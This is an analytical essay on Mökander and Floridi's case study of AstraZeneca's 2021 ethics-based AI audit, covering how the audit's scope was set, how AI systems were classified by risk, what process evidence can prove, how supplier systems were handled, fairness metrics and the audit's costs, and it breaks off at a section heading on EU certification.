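# Lessons from AstraZeneca's 2021 ethics-based AI audit

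## What was audited, and how the study was done

In the last quarter of 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside firm check whether its practices followed its own published principles for the ethical use of data and artificial intelligence. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the preparations and the audit from the inside. Jakob Mökander was then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and his supervisor was Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information.

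Mökander and Floridi's main finding is that the hardest problems were ordinary ones of corporate governance. AstraZeneca had to get independent divisions to follow one standard, decide which systems its rules covered, make sure employees had heard of the rules, and find a way to measure results. The choice of technical metrics mattered less. Mökander and Floridi concede that none of this will surprise management scholars. The finding still differed from earlier research on auditing AI, which had mostly either argued that such audits are necessary or designed metrics and tools for them.

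Ethics-based auditing is a structured process for checking the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation, process or technical system against moral principles or norms. "Ethics-based" refers to the standard the audit uses. Mökander and Floridi avoid the term "ethical audit" because readers might take it to mean an audit conducted ethically.

The method rests on two ideas. The first is that regular and transparent procedures make for good governance, because when an organisation follows known steps and records its decisions, other people can trace who decided what, and why. The second is that considering ethics while a system is being designed reveals risks before anyone is harmed. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), adds a third idea, that an auditor who is independent of the organisation will judge it more objectively.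 In 2021 these arguments were still mostly theoretical. Academics had designed and run audits of facial recognition and radiology software, but there was little research on how a private company conducts an ethics-based audit of itself.

### AstraZeneca and its ethics principles

AstraZeneca is a multinational based in Cambridge, England. Mökander and Floridi give it a turnover of $26bn and over 76,000 staff, figures from its 2020 annual report. In 2021, the year of the audit, it had 83,100 staff, according to its *Sustainability Report 2021*. The company already used AI widely. Its researchers used knowledge graphs (databases of linked biomedical facts) to study diseases and design clinical trials. Image recognition software cut the time for analysing medical images by over 30%, and language-processing software helped staff prioritise reports of adverse drug reactions.

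AstraZeneca had long-standing procedures for data management, quality and product safety, so any rules on AI had to fit alongside rules that employees already followed. Its business areas, such as research and development (R&D) and Commercial, operated largely independently, so the company let each one decide how to govern AI, as long as it followed a common set of ethics principles.

The board had published those principles in November 2020, after internal workshops and consultations with outside experts. They require the company's use of data and AI to be:

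- private and secure
- explainable and transparent
- fair
- accountable
- human-centric and socially beneficial

The main aim was to help employees and business partners handle the risks of AI. Mökander and Floridi also mention the company's brand and its wish to be ready for coming legislation. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal at the time.

A word like "fair" gives an auditor very little to check, so AstraZeneca wrote a compliance document that breaks each principle into more concrete statements. Under fairness, the company undertakes to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and commits to treating people and communities fairly and equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its AI systems. The first statement leads quite directly to audit questions, and the auditors did ask how project teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. But "endeavour" is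 a weak commitment, since a team can try, fail and still comply. The second statement is harder to use because it identifies where fairness matters but leaves "fairly" undefined, so an auditor and a project team would still have to agree on what counts as fair.

At least some of this wording had appeared before. *Why healthcare providers need a policy on AI ethics*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes AstraZeneca's public promise to be "open about the use, strengths and limitations" of its data and AI systems. The compliance document has almost the same line under transparency. In places, the company seems to have turned its public principles into working rules with little change.

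The compliance document was one of four company-wide initiatives to support the business areas. Another was the Responsible AI Playbook, an online guide to developing, testing and deploying AI. The R&D Data Office, which manages data for the company's researchers, developed the Playbook. All employees can use it to find guidelines and best practices, summaries of the regulations for different uses of AI, and examples of systems that do and do not fall under the ethics principles.

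AstraZeneca also set up two new bodies. An AI resolution board reviews high-risk uses of AI. A Responsible AI Consultancy Service offers ethical guidance, helps embed the ethics principles in practice, and monitors the governance of AI projects. The fourth initiative was the audit, the only one that relied on outsiders. There is a case for at least one outside check, because a consultancy service that both advises and monitors projects will sometimes be looking at the results of its own advice.

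### What kind of audit it was

The term "AI audit" covers several different exercises. Regulators audit AI systems to check whether they meet legal standards. Companies that build or use AI commission audits to reduce their own risks. Other parties, such as prospective customers, may want an audit before deciding how to deal with a company. AstraZeneca commissioned its audit itself, and no law required it. The audit's standard was the company's ethics principles, which concern what the company ought to do beyond its legal duties.

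The literature also separates internal audits, in which an organisation assesses itself, from external ones, in which an expert organisation does the assessing. External auditors usually have less access to internal processes, while internal auditors are prone to confirmation bias and may therefore miss serious flaws. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the work, but a professional services firm carried it out, so Mökander and Floridi class the audit as external.

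The audit was intended for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, who wanted to know how far the company had adopted its principles, so it was not a public certification of good conduct. The paper describes how the audit went, but does not include the external auditor's report or an overall verdict on adoption.

The work had two parts:

- a governance audit, which looked at structures and processes across the organisation
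- in-depth audits of chosen projects that either developed or used AI systems

Together they addressed two questions: whether the company's processes were sound and complete, and whether the different parts of the organisation kept to them.

Both parts were process audits, which examine how an organisation makes and documents decisions. The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documents. A technical audit examines the AI system itself, for example by reviewing its source code or studying its outputs for a wide range of inputs. For a model that sorts medical images, a process auditor would ask how the team chose its training images and who approved the model for use, while a technical auditor might compare the model's error rates across groups of patients. Even in the in-depth audits, nobody tested an AI system or reviewed code, datasets or model outputs in detail.

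Because the audit tested no models, it had few occasions to run into technical problems, so the paper's main finding, that organisational problems dominated, is not surprising. The study is good evidence that governance problems are serious, but weaker evidence that they are more serious than technical ones. Mökander nevertheless concludes in the thesis that the main bottleneck is the economic, social and organisational factors that keep companies from using existing tools rigorously, rather than a lack of tools. He may well be right, but a process audit at one company is not enough to settle the question.

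### How the researchers studied it

The paper is a longitudinal case study, meaning that it follows one organisation over time. The authors put the period at 12 months, and the fieldwork ran from the publication of the ethics principles in November 2020 to the end of the audit in December 2021. They set out to answer three questions:

- How do firms integrate ethics-based auditing with the governance structures they already have?
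- What challenges do they meet when they try to put it into practice?
- What are the best practices for preparing and conducting such an audit?

Companies seldom let researchers observe audits like this one. AstraZeneca was already funding Mökander's doctorate through a studentship at Oxford, and he used that relationship to propose the study. Mökander explains that he and Floridi also held extensive talks with a German car company that was planning an ethics-based audit, but it meant to run the audit internally, and they had no similar relationship through which to secure access. AstraZeneca also suited the study because it used AI for many different tasks, had a long record of working to ethical standards, and had just decided to hold an audit when he began his research in the autumn of 2020.

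Mökander attached himself to the R&D Data Office. He joined weekly meetings, read working documents and had access to the team's shared online folders. Some meetings were internal, and employees used them to prepare for the audit or discuss its results. In others, the external auditor's staff questioned employees and went through their documents. All the meetings were online because the staff were spread across several countries and Covid-19 restricted travel.

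He also held semi-structured interviews with 18 people, starting from a list of questions and then following the conversation. Each interview lasted one to two hours, and he interviewed some people more than once. The questions covered how people define an AI system, who is accountable for decisions about it, and what constraints they met during the audit. He found interviewees by "snowballing", in which one contact leads to the next, while trying to include different roles and backgrounds. He took notes instead of recording, to keep people comfortable, so the quotations in the paper come from notes rather than transcripts.

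He analysed the notes by labelling recurring topics and grouping the labels step by step. For example, he put "access" and "data storage" into a group called "data management", which became part of a theme about verifying claims. He grouped the 76 initial labels into 26 sub-themes and then into nine themes, which correspond to the paper's nine lessons.

The method suits the questions because someone who sits in on meetings for a year can see disagreements and changes of plan that a later survey would miss. But Mökander found his sample by approaching managers and developers in functions taking part in the audit, and each contact led him to others, so employees who had never heard of the ethics principles were less likely to be among the 18. Their views would have been useful in a study of how principles spread through a company.

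### Funding, secrecy and other limits

The most obvious concern is that AstraZeneca funded the research of the person who was studying it. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce results that the sponsor wants to hear. They reply that the university administered and paid out the studentship, so no money passed directly from the company to Mökander. They also told everyone involved that the research was independent and that its purpose was "constructively critical". These precautions are sensible, but Mökander still depended on AstraZeneca for both funding and access. He acknowledges that the company had a communications interest in being associated with research on responsible AI.

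A subtler difficulty is that he may have influenced the audit he was studying. AstraZeneca's managers and developers often asked him for advice, for instance on how to set the audit's scope or which metrics to use. He wanted to help without becoming a member of the audit team, so he withheld his own opinion and pointed them to sources on the options. He saved questions of shared interest for later, and one of these led to a joint paper with an AstraZeneca data policy director after the case study had ended. Directing people to particular reading is still a form of influence, so he may have slightly changed the process he describes.

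Mökander signed a non-disclosure agreement with the external auditor to attend the audit meetings, and the paper calls the auditor only "a leading professional services firm". The study of those meetings probably would not have happened without the agreement. But because the firm is unnamed, readers cannot look up its experience with AI or check whether it did other business with AstraZeneca, which would bear on its independence.

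Mökander and Floridi warn that a company's account of itself can be biased and that it has trade secrets to protect. They checked what employees told them against other sources. They describe AstraZeneca's efforts as "highly representative" of large firms with ethics principles for AI, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. Mökander supports this with his impressions from meetings with many other firms, most of which he says face similar challenges. The claim still looks strong for a single case. AstraZeneca appealed to him as a research site partly because it had long followed ethical standards, and a company without that history might struggle with more basic things.

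The study's most important limitation is that it did not measure the audit's effects on the behaviour of AI systems. The authors chose only to observe and describe the difficulties of carrying out an ethics-based audit, because the ethical risks of a particular system are hard to assess. Measuring the effects would have meant examining AstraZeneca's systems before and after the audit, and ideally comparing them with similar unaudited systems. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether the audit made any of the company's AI systems fairer or safer.

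## Deciding which systems to audit and against which standard

Before an auditor can check a company's AI against its ethics principles, the company has to decide which systems and processes those principles cover, which is called the policy's material scope. AstraZeneca struggled to define this scope. It also had to work out how to hold independent business areas to one standard and what to do about systems that other companies had built.

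### What counts as AI

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI. Some use the term for software agents with some autonomy, others for a set of computing techniques, and others for a branch of science and engineering. Defining AI is awkward for a drug company because its scientists were using statistics to test medicines long before anyone called such work AI.

AstraZeneca's internal auditors worried that too narrow a definition of AI could let risky systems escape notice. But some managers and statisticians in IT and R&D thought a broad definition would add red tape to well-established methods. One manager told Mökander and Floridi that the team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

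Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, recall "countless meetings" about where to strike the balance. Mökander and Floridi wrote this companion paper with three employees of AstraZeneca's R&D Data Office who had helped shape the company's AI governance.

Part of the difficulty is that an ethical problem can lie in the decision itself. Choosing which patients receive an experimental drug, for example, raises questions of fairness whether a doctor or a program does it. Companies also already have procedures for supervising human decisions and managing data, so rules on AI are most useful where those procedures leave a gap.

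AstraZeneca handled the dispute by largely giving up on defining AI precisely. It kept a high-level definition, which Mökander and Floridi describe as flexible enough for each business area to refine, and put the practical guidance in its Responsible AI Playbook. The playbook lists functional capabilities (things a system can do, such as emulating cognitive tasks) with concrete examples of each.

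Two of these examples involve statistical tests. A t-test shows whether the difference between two groups' averages, such as the average blood pressure of patients who took a drug and patients who took a placebo, is larger than chance would easily explain. The Playbook excludes a t-test that someone runs during data analysis, but it includes an automated statistical test that informs decisions affecting people, for example by sorting patients into treatment groups in a clinical trial.

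The mathematics could be equally simple in both cases. The difference is that the trial software runs automatically and its output helps determine a person's treatment. This is a sensible place to draw the line, and it partly answers the manager's objection. A team can't exempt itself just because its techniques are old, and it also has to consider how the results are used.

Many cases fall between the two examples. Suppose a program runs a t-test every night and emails the result to a committee that can stop a trial. The test is automated and could affect patients, but the committee members are experts who would have seen much the same analysis anyway. Reasonable managers could disagree about whether the program is in scope.

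AstraZeneca classified the systems in scope as low, medium or high risk. The level depends on the types of risk a system poses to people and the organisation, and on how far it makes decisions without human judgement. Higher-risk systems are subject to stricter governance. The European Commission took a similar risk-based approach in its draft AI Act.

Autonomy is a sensible criterion because a person who reviews each decision can catch mistakes, but people can disagree about how autonomous a system is. A system that only makes recommendations seems less autonomous, but if busy staff accept nearly all of them, their review adds little. An auditor would want to know whether staff are allowed to overrule the system and how often they do.

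### Three ways to classify AI systems

Mökander and Floridi conclude from AstraZeneca's difficulties that a company setting the scope of an audit has to trade off precision, ease of use and generality. A list of named systems would be precise and easy to use, but would not cover systems built later. A phrase like "software that emulates cognitive tasks" covers new systems too, but people will disagree about what it includes. A long questionnaire could be both precise and general, but would take a lot of staff time.

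Mökander later returned to the problem in a paper he wrote with an AstraZeneca employee. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing ways of classifying AI systems for governance and sorts them into three models.

Under the Switch, a system is in scope if it meets every requirement on a short list, and out of scope otherwise. The paper's example is a definition from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, that requires a system to have some autonomy and to adapt to its context. This definition excludes expert systems that only arrange information for a human and do not adapt. It would probably also exclude a fixed, automated test for assigning patients to trial arms, which AstraZeneca wanted to include.

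The Ladder sorts systems by how much harm they could do. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, judging potential harm by its likelihood and severity:

1. Negligible potential for harm: no special measures.
2. Some potential: measures such as transparency duties or monitoring.
3. Regular or significant potential: additional measures, such as approval before use.
4. Serious potential: additional measures, such as continuous oversight by a supervisory body.
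5. Untenable potential: a complete or partial ban.

The Matrix classifies each system along several dimensions. The OECD uses four: context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Each has subdivisions, such as the sector and whether the user is an expert. The dimensions affect one another, which makes the classification hard to use. For instance, healthcare is a critical sector, but a hospital's time-tracking software is not necessarily a critical system.

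Mökander and colleagues judged the models by whether they are fit for purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. These criteria only partly overlap with the trade-off from the case study. For example, "generalisable" could mean that a scope works across different departments, while "stable" means that it will still work in a few years.

| Model | Fit for purpose | Simple and clear | Stable over time |
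|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Often covers too much or too little | Yes, even for non-experts | Depends on the requirements; capabilities date more slowly than named techniques |
| Ladder | Yes, because it looks at the risks of each use | Less so, because someone must assess the risk first | Yes, because it does not depend on a particular technology |
| Matrix | Good for choosing precautions, less helpful for setting a scope | No | Less so, because its categories can become obsolete |

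Organisations can combine the models. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act first used a Switch, a definition broad enough to include statistical approaches, and then a Ladder to pick out the systems that needed more oversight. AstraZeneca's approach looks similar, with the Playbook's examples working as a rough Switch and the three risk levels forming a Ladder. The company's Switch was narrower than the Commission's because it explicitly excluded ordinary statistical tests.

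Neither study measured how consistently people applied a classification. A simple test would be to give ten managers the same twenty system descriptions and count how often they agreed. Without such a test, the ratings in the table are informed judgements. The authors who made them include an AstraZeneca employee, although the paper does not rate AstraZeneca's own scheme.

The Ladder has another weakness when staff rate their own projects. Mökander and colleagues note that executives under pressure to cut costs may not want too many problems flagged, and that a developer may prefer to handle a risk quietly rather than report it and perhaps lose the project. AstraZeneca designed its approach so that managers and developers could work out for themselves whether the ethics principles applied. That saves time, but it gives the first decision to people who may gain from a lower rating. An auditor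 could check the ratings by independently re-rating a sample of systems, including some that their owners placed out of scope.

### Auditing without a full inventory

That kind of check would have been difficult at AstraZeneca. Examples can help an employee classify a system, but they do not produce a complete list of the company's AI systems, and Mökander and Floridi report that the approach made such a list hard to assemble. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select the projects for the in-depth audits.

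Relying on teams and managers to put projects forward for audit is a serious weakness. A team that believes its work involves no AI will not put a project forward, and a manager who has a choice may offer a tidy, well-documented one. Mökander and Floridi do not report that anyone steered the auditors away from bad projects, but the auditors had no full list of projects to check the selection against.

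The gap also limits what anyone can conclude from the results. If auditors find good practice in all ten projects they examine, a reader still needs to know whether the company has twenty such projects or five hundred, and how the ten were chosen. The in-depth audits could still be accurate for the projects they covered, but they could not show how typical their findings were. The governance audit did not depend on the sample in the same way because it examined company-wide structures.

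Mökander and Floridi conclude that it will be hard for an audit to produce verifiable claims until the whole organisation accepts the material scope. But staff could all agree on the Playbook and still have no record of which systems it covers. An auditor would probably find a rough, slightly overinclusive register more useful than a perfect definition, because it would provide a list to sample from. The register could include borderline systems without subjecting them to the full set of rules, which would address some of the statisticians' concerns about red tape.

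### One standard for independent business areas

People who agree that a system is in scope may still disagree about what makes it risky. AstraZeneca's business areas differed in their digital maturity, economic pressures, staff training and types of AI. Mökander and Floridi illustrate this with R&D and Commercial.

R&D routinely builds AI systems to help discover and test drugs, so understanding the underlying statistics is close to its core business. A central Data Office manages its data. In Commercial, sales representatives typically use analytics software, such as predictive models, to help them do their jobs. Analytics there is largely decentralised, and staff get access to local market knowledge and health data by working with outside partners.

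Many R&D employees work directly with patients or their data, and they tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while Commercial employees tended to see it in financial or contractual terms. Even employees who focused on patients could take a narrow view of risk. One interviewee said that colleagues with years of experience in data protection immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". This account is probably less reliable for Commercial than for R&D, because Mökander spent his year with the R&D Data Office.

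These differences could make the risk levels inconsistent. For example, someone in Commercial reviewing a tool that predicts which clinics will need more of a medicine might consider the cost of a wrong forecast and rate the tool as low-risk. Someone in R&D might ask whether it uses patient records and rate it higher. Both could claim to be following AstraZeneca's criteria, which cover risks to people and to the organisation.

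Mökander and Floridi call both perspectives valid, and they do reflect what people in different jobs have to worry about. But the audit's standard was a set of ethics principles that includes privacy, fairness and human dignity. A purchase can be financially sound even if the software treats patients unfairly, so an audit of Commercial that considered only financial and contractual risk would miss much of what the principles cover.

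#### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

To deal with these differences, Mökander and Floridi borrow a distinction from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body. CDEI (2021) defined compliance assurance as comparing a system with an existing set of standards, and risk assurance as asking an open-ended question about how a system works. Mökander and Floridi narrow compliance assurance to checking a system against existing laws and regulations. They recommend harmonising compliance assurance across business areas and adapting risk assurance to how each area understands risk.

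The focus of harmonisation changed from compliance assurance in the original paper to risk assurance in the companion paper, published about six months later. In the companion paper, Mökander and colleagues warn that regulations vary between countries and sectors, so it is not always feasible to check every part of a multinational against the same substantive standards. They consider it "both possible and desirable" to put all parts of the organisation through harmonised risk audits.

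The later paper does not seem to be a simple change of mind, since Mökander repeats the original recommendation in his 2023 thesis, which also cites the companion paper. A footnote in the original paper, which he keeps in the thesis, may reconcile the two. In it, Mökander and Floridi explain that the audit had the same control objective (the result a company's checks are supposed to secure) in every business area, but the method of verification varied.

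This works well for risk assurance. The common objective might be that each area identifies and manages the ways its AI could harm people. An R&D team could show the auditors how it chose its training data, while a Commercial team could show how it had questioned a supplier. Every area would have to meet the same objective, but the evidence could differ between areas. The companion paper similarly allows for local adaptation and calls for managers to have room to justify their own choices.

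The footnote does not resolve the tension for compliance assurance. If two countries have different laws on health data, the standard itself differs, and changing the method of verification does not remove that difference. The company could adopt a broader objective, such as "every area obeys the laws that apply to it", and use the same procedure everywhere, for example by asking each area to list its legal duties and provide evidence that it meets them. This would fit the original paper's recommendation to harmonise audit procedures and the companion paper's warning about substantive standards. But it would reverse the footnote's arrangement, because the method would stay the same while the detailed standard varied.

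The distinction is also hard to apply to this audit. AstraZeneca's ethics principles go beyond the law, so checking against them is not compliance assurance in Mökander and Floridi's sense. It could count as compliance assurance under CDEI's broader definition, because the principles and the compliance document are an existing set of standards. CDEI's definition is more useful here because, although national laws may force a company to vary its legal checks, nothing forces it to have different ethics principles in each division.

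AstraZeneca seems to have used this freedom at least once. In a footnote to the preprint of the companion paper, Mökander and colleagues explain that the company interpreted transparency as a procedural duty. Every business area had to be open about its use of AI and about the strengths and limitations of its systems. R&D and Commercial can meet that duty with different documents, and an auditor can still hold both to it. Fairness is harder to define procedurally, because two areas could follow the same procedure and reach different views of what is fair.

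An undated AstraZeneca job advertisement, *Senior Director, AI Governance*, also combines common principles with a local strategy. The director leads an AI governance strategy specifically for R&D and applies the company's principles of responsible use.

### Systems from suppliers and partners

A common standard is difficult to enforce when another company has built the system, and AstraZeneca often works with outside firms. In 2019 it began working with BenevolentAI, a British start-up, to study chronic kidney disease by combining AstraZeneca's data and scientific expertise with the start-up's knowledge graph. In 2021 it started working with GRAIL, an American healthcare company, to evaluate technology for detecting cancer early.

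The auditors could question AstraZeneca's own developers about their datasets. For systems from outside vendors, neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully see the training data or the vendor's internal processes. One participant in an audit meeting said of a partner's data, "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success," and told the auditors to ask the partner.

The employee had already tried to do the right thing. More training or a better-written principle would not have helped, since AstraZeneca did not have the information. The problem is likely to be worse in Commercial, which relies more on bought software, so an audit that works only for in-house systems would examine R&D much more closely than Commercial.

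Mökander and Floridi worry that if systems built in-house face strict checks and outside systems do not, managers may send their riskiest projects to suppliers. Floridi calls a similar practice "ethics dumping", in which an organisation exports unethical work to places with weaker rules or enforcement. The danger is plausible, but the case study contains no example of AstraZeneca outsourcing a project for this reason. Companies have many ordinary reasons to use suppliers, including cost and expertise, so an auditor would need to find out why a team bought a system before suspecting it of trying to avoid the checks.

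The recommended remedy is to apply the same requirements to every AI system the company uses, wherever it comes from. Audits should include a review of procurement, and the company should add ethical criteria to its existing purchasing process instead of creating a separate one. Contracts with research partners should also require alignment with the company's AI policies.

Procurement is a good time to ask a supplier for information, because a buyer who can still choose another supplier has more power to insist on it. An employee who asks for training data years later may have no right to see it. The contract could specify what the supplier must disclose, who may inspect it, and whether those rights extend to an outside auditor.

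The remedy has limits. A small customer may not be able to dictate terms to a large software company, and even a large customer may need a product that only one firm sells. The supplier may also have legitimate reasons to withhold data, such as patient privacy or trade secrets. As a reasonable compromise, the buyer could ask for a datasheet, a structured description of where a dataset came from and what it contains. The buyer could also use its own data to test the finished system. Such a technical audit, which AstraZeneca's process audit did not include, would provide evidence that does not depend entirely on the supplier's word.

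Other drug companies have recognised the same problem. Novo Nordisk's *Data ethics* includes principles from IFPMA, an international pharmaceutical trade body, under which members should tell third parties about the principles and expect them to comply. Suppliers are more likely to accept such an expectation than a right of inspection, but it gives an auditor much less information. If a supplier replies that it follows the principles, the auditor still cannot see how it trained the system.

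## Gathering evidence, measuring results and counting the cost

The auditors could learn more about AstraZeneca's own projects than about its suppliers' systems, but they still relied on sample documents from employees and interviews with decision-makers. Mökander and Floridi call this an assessment based on "management representation", meaning the evidence comes from the managers whose work the auditor is checking.

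### Open questions and checklists

The auditors asked open-ended questions, rather than recording a yes or no for each item on a checklist, so that managers and developers could explain how and why they had built a system. For example, they asked whether AstraZeneca had rules about when and how it used AI, and what evidence could show that a system was "fair" or "robust". One auditor said that the rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

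Suppose a checklist includes an item on whether a team looked for bias in its training data. One team might tick "yes" after counting the men and women in the dataset, and another after comparing a model's errors across a dozen groups of patients. An open question would reveal the difference, and the auditor could then ask the first team why it hadn't checked other characteristics.

Checklists have advantages too. Michael Madaio and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed practitioners and designed a fairness checklist with them. Mökander and Floridi cite this work to argue that checklists turn ad hoc habits into a formal process and strengthen the position of employees who raise concerns. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to an unfinished item instead of a personal misgiving. But Madaio and colleagues recognised that a procedure alone can't settle conflicts between values,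 according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Other researchers have warned that checklists can reduce an audit to box-ticking.

The results of open questions depend on the interviewer's skill and the interviewee's fluency. Open questions also make it harder to compare two teams, or the same team in different years. A sensible compromise would be to ask every team the same core questions and then follow up freely. Mökander and Floridi saw open questions work well in the meetings, but nobody tried a checklist on the same projects, so they can't say how much a checklist would have missed.

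### What interviews and documents can prove

The lack of technical tests surprised some employees. One complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and whether documents were complete, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The same participant had already tried and failed to get a partner's training data.

Mökander and Floridi defend the process audit on three grounds. People can understand a technology through its design and intended purpose, even when its inner workings are opaque. A process audit is also easier to arrange than a code audit because it requires less access to proprietary data. Finally, it lets the auditor and the company improve the procedures that will shape future systems, instead of only assigning blame for past ones.

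They also argue that outsiders can verify claims about AI systems from public information alone. That argument is less convincing here because the work they cite concerns recommendation systems, whose outputs users can often see. An outsider can't see how an internal model sorts patients for a clinical trial, and interviewing its developers is not a substitute for seeing it.

Process evidence works best for claims about a company's quality management system, the procedures by which it plans, checks and corrects its work. For example, a company might have a rule that no team may release an image-analysis model until a named reviewer has approved its test results for older patients. An auditor could read the rule, interview the reviewer and look up the approvals for recent releases. If all three matched, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the check existed and that those teams had followed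 it.

The auditor still wouldn't know whether the models worked well for older patients, because the tests might have been poor or hospitals might have changed their scanners since the reviewer approved the results. Mökander and Floridi accept that a process audit cannot verify the effects that autonomous, self-learning systems have over time in changing environments. A process audit can also miss problems in a model that never changes, because the model can be unfair from its first day and a well-documented procedure may not catch it.

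Claims about procedures also need care, because a manager may be wrong or misleading in an interview, and a team can write a document the week before the audit. In a footnote to their preprint, Mökander and Floridi cite the argument that public documentation is useful largely because writing it makes an organisation consider how to build systems that it can present well. That is a good reason to require documents, but the organisation's wish to present its systems well is also a reason not to accept the documents without checking them.

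Meeting minutes, test logs and other records made at the time for another purpose are harder to tidy up afterwards. An auditor should also look for cases where a review stopped or changed a project, since a review process that has never done either may be a formality. Such cases would have been especially valuable at AstraZeneca, because the business helped choose the projects for the in-depth audits.

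### Why results are hard to measure

AstraZeneca's audit measured processes, such as how closely teams followed best practices in software development and whether they had appropriate safeguards. Even simple metrics like these are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

For example, a company might track the share of its AI projects that have a completed risk assessment. If managers then have to reach 100%, teams can raise the figure without reducing the risks, either by filling in the form without much thought or by deciding that a borderline project isn't AI.

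Measuring the AI systems directly raises other problems. Ethics principles can conflict, so a better result on one may mean a worse result on another. To check whether a model makes more mistakes for one ethnic group, a team needs to know patients' ethnicity, but protecting privacy means collecting less personal data. A single principle can also be measured in many ways. Mökander and Floridi point to a list of more than 20 fairness metrics that Sandra Wachter and colleagues compiled, with a guide to choosing among them.

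The choice of fairness measure can matter, as two common ideas of fairness show. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate for each group, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for people who are similar in ways relevant to the decision.

In an invented example, a company selects patients for a clinical trial from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 40 people are medically eligible, and in group B, 20 are. The table compares three selection rules, assuming the company makes as few mistakes as each rule allows.

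| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Eligible people rejected | Ineligible people admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select exactly the eligible people | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Select 30% of each group | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Select 20% of each group | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The first rule treats equally eligible people alike, but selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Selecting 30% of each group achieves demographic parity by dropping 10 eligible people from group A and admitting 10 ineligible people from group B. Admitting ineligible people could be dangerous, because eligibility rules exist partly to protect patients whom the drug might harm. Selecting 20% of each group avoids that danger but turns away half of the eligible people in group A.

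The two definitions of fairness don't conflict if the groups have equal eligibility rates. With 30 eligible people in each group, selecting exactly those people satisfies both definitions, so Mökander and Floridi's description of them as "mutually exclusive" is too strong.

#### Metrics as a prompt for discussion

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt ethical discussion, inform design choices and make a system's values visible, rather than to decide whether the system is "ethical". They considered the audit most fruitful when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors debated different ways of measuring a model's properties. Mökander and colleagues take the same position in the companion paper.

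The trial example supports them up to a point. A difference of 20 percentage points is a reason to ask why fewer people in group B are eligible, but it doesn't prove that the selection is unfair. The cause could be a sound medical reason or an old exclusion rule that nobody has questioned for years, and a fairness score could not show which.

Mökander and Floridi also mention Pareto frontiers, which show the options where improving one measure means worsening another. In the example, the company starts with a 20-point gap and no wrong decisions, and each point it takes off the gap adds at least one wrong decision. A chart of these options would show how many wrong decisions it takes to narrow or close the gap, but people would still have to decide whether to accept them.

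However, expert discussion alone gives a board or regulator little to act on. A board needs to know whether things have improved since last year and which business area needs attention. A regulator may have to decide whether a company can use a particular system.

It would be better to use the discussion to choose a few measures for each type of system, and to set limits before anyone sees the results. If a system crossed a limit, a named person would have to investigate and either fix the problem or explain why the result was acceptable, since crossing a limit would not prove that the system was unethical. Teams could still game the limits, so the company would need to review them regularly, but it could at least compare results from one year to the next.

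### What changed inside the company

The audit affected AstraZeneca before it started. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the ethics principles, and business areas had a reason to develop governance procedures they could show the auditors. Mökander and Floridi therefore see an audit as a way to prompt change as well as to find problems.

Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit had become a goal in itself, another example of Goodhart's law. One had to remind the team that they were doing the work not "because of the audit but to do the right thing". A deadline can get people to write a missing procedure, but they may lose interest in it once the auditors leave. The fieldwork ended with the audit, so the study can't show whether the new habits lasted.

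The audit's influence is also hard to separate from everything else the company was doing. One employee said that working with the AI Ethics and Governance team had been helpful because it raised new points to consider when developing an AI system. But the employee was praising an internal team, which could have given the same advice without an audit.

Getting people to accept the principles had been slow. AstraZeneca consulted executives about strategy, senior developers about risks, and the heads of business areas about how the principles fitted with existing codes of conduct. Writing the principles took over six months, and embedding them across the business took another year. Even during the audit, parts of the company did not know about the compliance document.

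A team that has never seen the ethics principles might still happen to meet many of their requirements by following older rules on privacy or product safety. But it would be unlikely to notice a requirement that the older rules left out.

Mökander and Floridi make three recommendations for communicating with staff:

- Senior executives should support the message.
- The company should explain how the audit procedures are relevant to employees' daily tasks.
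- It should also explain why the procedures are needed, so that staff know they don't duplicate existing ones.

The advice is sensible, particularly for employees who already receive many messages about governance initiatives. It comes from observation rather than a comparison of campaigns, so the study can't show which of the three matters most. A company could check its progress cheaply by asking a random sample of relevant staff whether they know the compliance document and when they last used it.

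Awareness may not be enough if a manager rewards a team only for finishing quickly. Mökander and colleagues add in the companion paper that governance should fit the incentives of individuals and business areas, and that employees need ways to raise problems without fear of blame.

### What the audit cost

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly 3.6 people working full-time at 40 hours a week. Mökander and Floridi don't make clear whose hours these were, but the companion paper attributes them to AstraZeneca's employees and treats the external auditor's fee as an additional cost. Neither paper gives the fee, so the total cost is unknown.

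The preparation took much more time than the audit. About four full-time staff drove and coordinated AI governance at AstraZeneca during 2020 and 2021, and senior leaders and other employees also contributed time. Four people working 40 hours a week for 46 weeks would put in over 7,000 hours, more than three times the hours for the audit. A company that already has principles and procedures could therefore expect to spend less overall than AstraZeneca did, while one that budgets only for the audit may underestimate the total. Following the auditor's recommendations also brings later costs, for example from adding a step to software development or having people oversee a system continuously.

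#### The comparison with EU certification

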